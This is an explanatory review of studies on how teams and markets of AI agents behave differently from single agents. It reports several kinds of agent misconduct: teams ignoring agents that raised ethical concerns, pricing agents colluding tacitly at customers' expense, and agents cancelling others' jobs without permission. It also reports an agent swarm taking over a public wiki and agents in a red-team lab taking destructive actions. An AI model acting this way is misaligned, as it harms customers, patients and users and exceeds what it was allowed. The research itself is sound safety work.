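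With Claude Opus 4.1, teams' proposals were better for business but less ethical than single agents' proposals. An AI judge scored single agents 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. This was partly because single agents refused more often and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, also rated single agents as more ethical, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for teams.

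Some agents in the teams raised ethical concerns by email. The other agents ignored the messages, stopped writing to the agents who had sent them, and finished the proposal without their help.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such gaps and for remedies. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to meet the safety goal, at an average cost of $1,445 or more. Within the budget it could treat only 14 people, half the number who had sepsis.

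The other programming task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The misinformation tended to attract more readers, so again no program could meet both the safety goal and the business goal.

For each task, the researchers compared a single programmer with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work, and the programmers could not message one another. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single programmer's. For the first task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught; for the second, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

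| Model | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on the patient task and the smallest on the news task. A hospital that tested only one Mythos agent would not have learned that a team would miss many more patients. Testing the team on the news task would also have been misleading.

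Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume somebody else will deal with a problem. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the record of each agent's work and note, with supporting quotations, whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Although a team had nine agents that could have done these things, with Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents.

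Across the five models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than the team's. When the researchers adjusted statistically for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 4 points, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. On the news task they account for only 16%, which could be due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains the sepsis result much better than the news result, which it explains poorly. Even for sepsis, the researchers observed these behaviours but did not control them, so something else might explain part of the link.

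They also tried several remedies. The next table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, again in percentage points.

| Change | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for the whole team | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Both a safety lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
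| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The most reliable remedy was to combine a written specification with a safety lead who could change any file in the project. On the sepsis task, most of the benefit of group chat came from Mythos Preview, and chat did not help Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer on the sepsis task that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap either. Perhaps an agent can still leave a shared duty to the others, which the safety lead could not do.

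On the consulting jobs, adding an independent ethics lead made Opus 4.1's teams more ethical than the single agent.

An obvious weakness of the safety score is that a program that treats everybody would catch every case of sepsis, at $4,000 per patient. The researchers took the single agent's compromise between safety and cost as the right one, but the hospital had also asked for a low budget, so some of the gap may reflect a different compromise between the two conflicting goals. This is less of an excuse for a team that never ran its finished program and so didn't know how many patients it was missing.

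Better models may not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues found that replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap on the consulting and sepsis tasks but left it unchanged on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues then found large gaps on the sepsis task with the later models Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The comparison is not exact, because Shen and colleagues organised their teams differently.

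### One agent for everyone, or one each?

Those programmers all worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people who share something. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, with a team in which each person has their own agent. They used 77 scenarios and tested up to five models in each setting: Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Qwen3.8-max. They chose requests that a single agent could easily handle, so testing agents alone would have given little warning of the results.

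In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. As a coordinator, Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

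In the second, four programmers wanted their corrections included in a software release, but there was not enough time to test every correction. Opus 5 achieved 92% of the best possible value as a coordinator and 81% as a team. The coordinator nearly always dealt with the most valuable corrections first, but the team often did not.

In the third setting, a fully booked clinic, agents had to fit in urgent patients and find new appointments for the people they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 93% of cases as a coordinator and 57% as a team. When each patient explained everything in one call, the figures were 97% and 93%. But in 80% of the scattered cases that Opus 5's team failed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end, and the patient still did not get an appointment in time. Opus 5's teams also did worse with more communication,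 succeeding in 81% of cases when the agents could share only the calendar and patients' notes, and in about 70% when they could also send messages.

In the fourth, personal assistants ordered food or booked lodgings for a group in which one person had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did. In at least 94% of team runs, an agent sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of runs, depending on the model.

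The most effective remedies also differed by task. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with about 46% for trying again. Letting only one lead agent place the order was hardly better than trying again. In the computing task, however, Claude teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when they had a lead told to put the most valuable jobs first. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, though the same instructions might also have helped the coordinator.

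The coordinator scores better, but it sees everyone's request and decides whose matters most, a drawback the scores don't measure. Colleagues in one laboratory might accept this, but rival companies probably would not, which would leave separate agents as the only option.

### The same choices with different results

Two groups' choices can add up to the same total and still lead to very different results, depending on how the choices are split between the groups. Suppose two groups of nine drivers each have a main road that can carry six cars and a side road that can carry three. If six drivers in each group take the main road, everyone gets through. If nine take it in one group and three in the other, the total is still twelve, but the first group's main road jams while the second group's is half empty.

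*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a similar effect in groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. The researchers added a number to each agent's instructions. In some groups all nine agents got the same number, and in others each got a different one. Across all the groups, the two arrangements used the same set of instructions and differed only in which agents were grouped together.

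With the model Sol, agents chose the option labelled A 160 times out of 216 in the first arrangement and 158 times in the second. Yet no group completed all eight jobs when its members had the same number, while 9 of the 24 groups did when the numbers differed. With Gemini, 1 group completed all eight jobs when the numbers were the same, and 13 did when they differed. Haiku agents chose A every time, whatever number they had.

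This is the clearest evidence here against relying on tests of individual agents. A tester who recorded every agent's choices but not which agents worked together would have seen almost no difference between the two arrangements.

### Prices and first offers

A company can test its own team of agents before using it, but in a market it also faces agents that belong to others. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing companies over 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise its company's long-term profit. It could see both companies' past prices, but could not communicate with its competitor and did not know the competitor was a computer.

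If the product costs $1 to make, the formulas for this simulated market imply a price of about $1.47 under ordinary competition. A monopolist that owned both companies would charge about $1.92 and earn about 50% more.

The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each, and the agents set prices above the competitive level under both. Agents told not to do anything that undermined profitability sometimes charged more than a monopolist would. Those told that a lower price usually increases sales volume typically charged much less.

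The agents' written plans help explain this. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers also went back to early rounds and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent then set higher prices.

Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it did best in an earlier test in which each model set prices without a competitor. When GPT-4 agents then competed with each other, they kept prices high at customers' expense. Someone who read one agent's plans might have suspected trouble, although human managers often prefer to avoid price wars too. The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and found the same pattern.

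*Institutional AI* (2026) describes another experiment, from 2024, in which companies run by language models divided several markets among themselves without communicating. It uses the same setting to study how to govern such collusion.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger simulated market at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant might have to find a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has live music, question the restaurants' own agents, compare prices and pay. A meal that missed any of the customer's requirements was worth nothing.

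When the search tool showed only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search tool, lengthening the list from 3 businesses to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are now more than a year old, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so current models might do better.

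All the models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A tester could discover this bias by sending one assistant a few invented offers. The effect on the market would be harder to predict, because it depends on whether restaurants react by answering faster instead of serving better food.

### When groups do better

Companies use teams of agents because teams can get more done. In Shen and colleagues' study, the teams with the less ethical proposals also had the better business plans. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used many agents together to get its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But they also cite one study that found a single agent often matches a team of identical agents, and another that found coordination lowers accuracy on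 tasks that agents have to do in sequence.

A well-organised group can also be safer. Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams with a safety lead and a written specification caught about 8 percentage points more sepsis cases than single agents did. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that their survey almost entirely neglects the benefits of groups, which may include more robust systems and new ways to make single agents safe.

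### From simulations to public life

Agents already act together outside simulations. Paliskara and colleagues point to two incidents from 2026. One involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In the other, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a public wiki in Germany. Such incidents show that the danger is real, but it is hard to say how much the group contributed without knowing what one agent would have done with the same task and access.

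Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study in which researchers spent several weeks trying to make autonomous agents misbehave in a live laboratory, a setting between a simulation and a public incident. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some took destructive actions that affected whole systems.

The controlled experiments cover only a few families of models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude. Shen and colleagues also tried GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Mini and did not find the same gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone. Differences between families can be large. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents played a cooperation game over several generations, and new agents could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time throughout, while groups of Gemini agents often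 fell below 60%. The results also come from a small group of researchers. Anthropic employees co-wrote *Aligning AI Teams*, *Worse Together* and Shen and colleagues' paper, and two of the three share most of their authors.

The studies have no common measure of a group's safety. One counts missed patients, another counts misinformation, and a third compares prices with those in a competitive market, so a gap of 59 points in one cannot be ranked against a gap of 3 in another. Cooperation counts as success when agents share a computing budget but as failure when they keep prices high. A single score can also hide bad behaviour. In the computing task, the GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission, and the runs in which this happened usually scored higher than the others.

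One shared measure might be the difference between what a group does and what researchers predicted from tests of its members. Researchers would have to write down their predictions before the experiment, then repeat it with many models and kinds of group. That would be expensive. Running one team of Opus 5 agents through each of the 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes.
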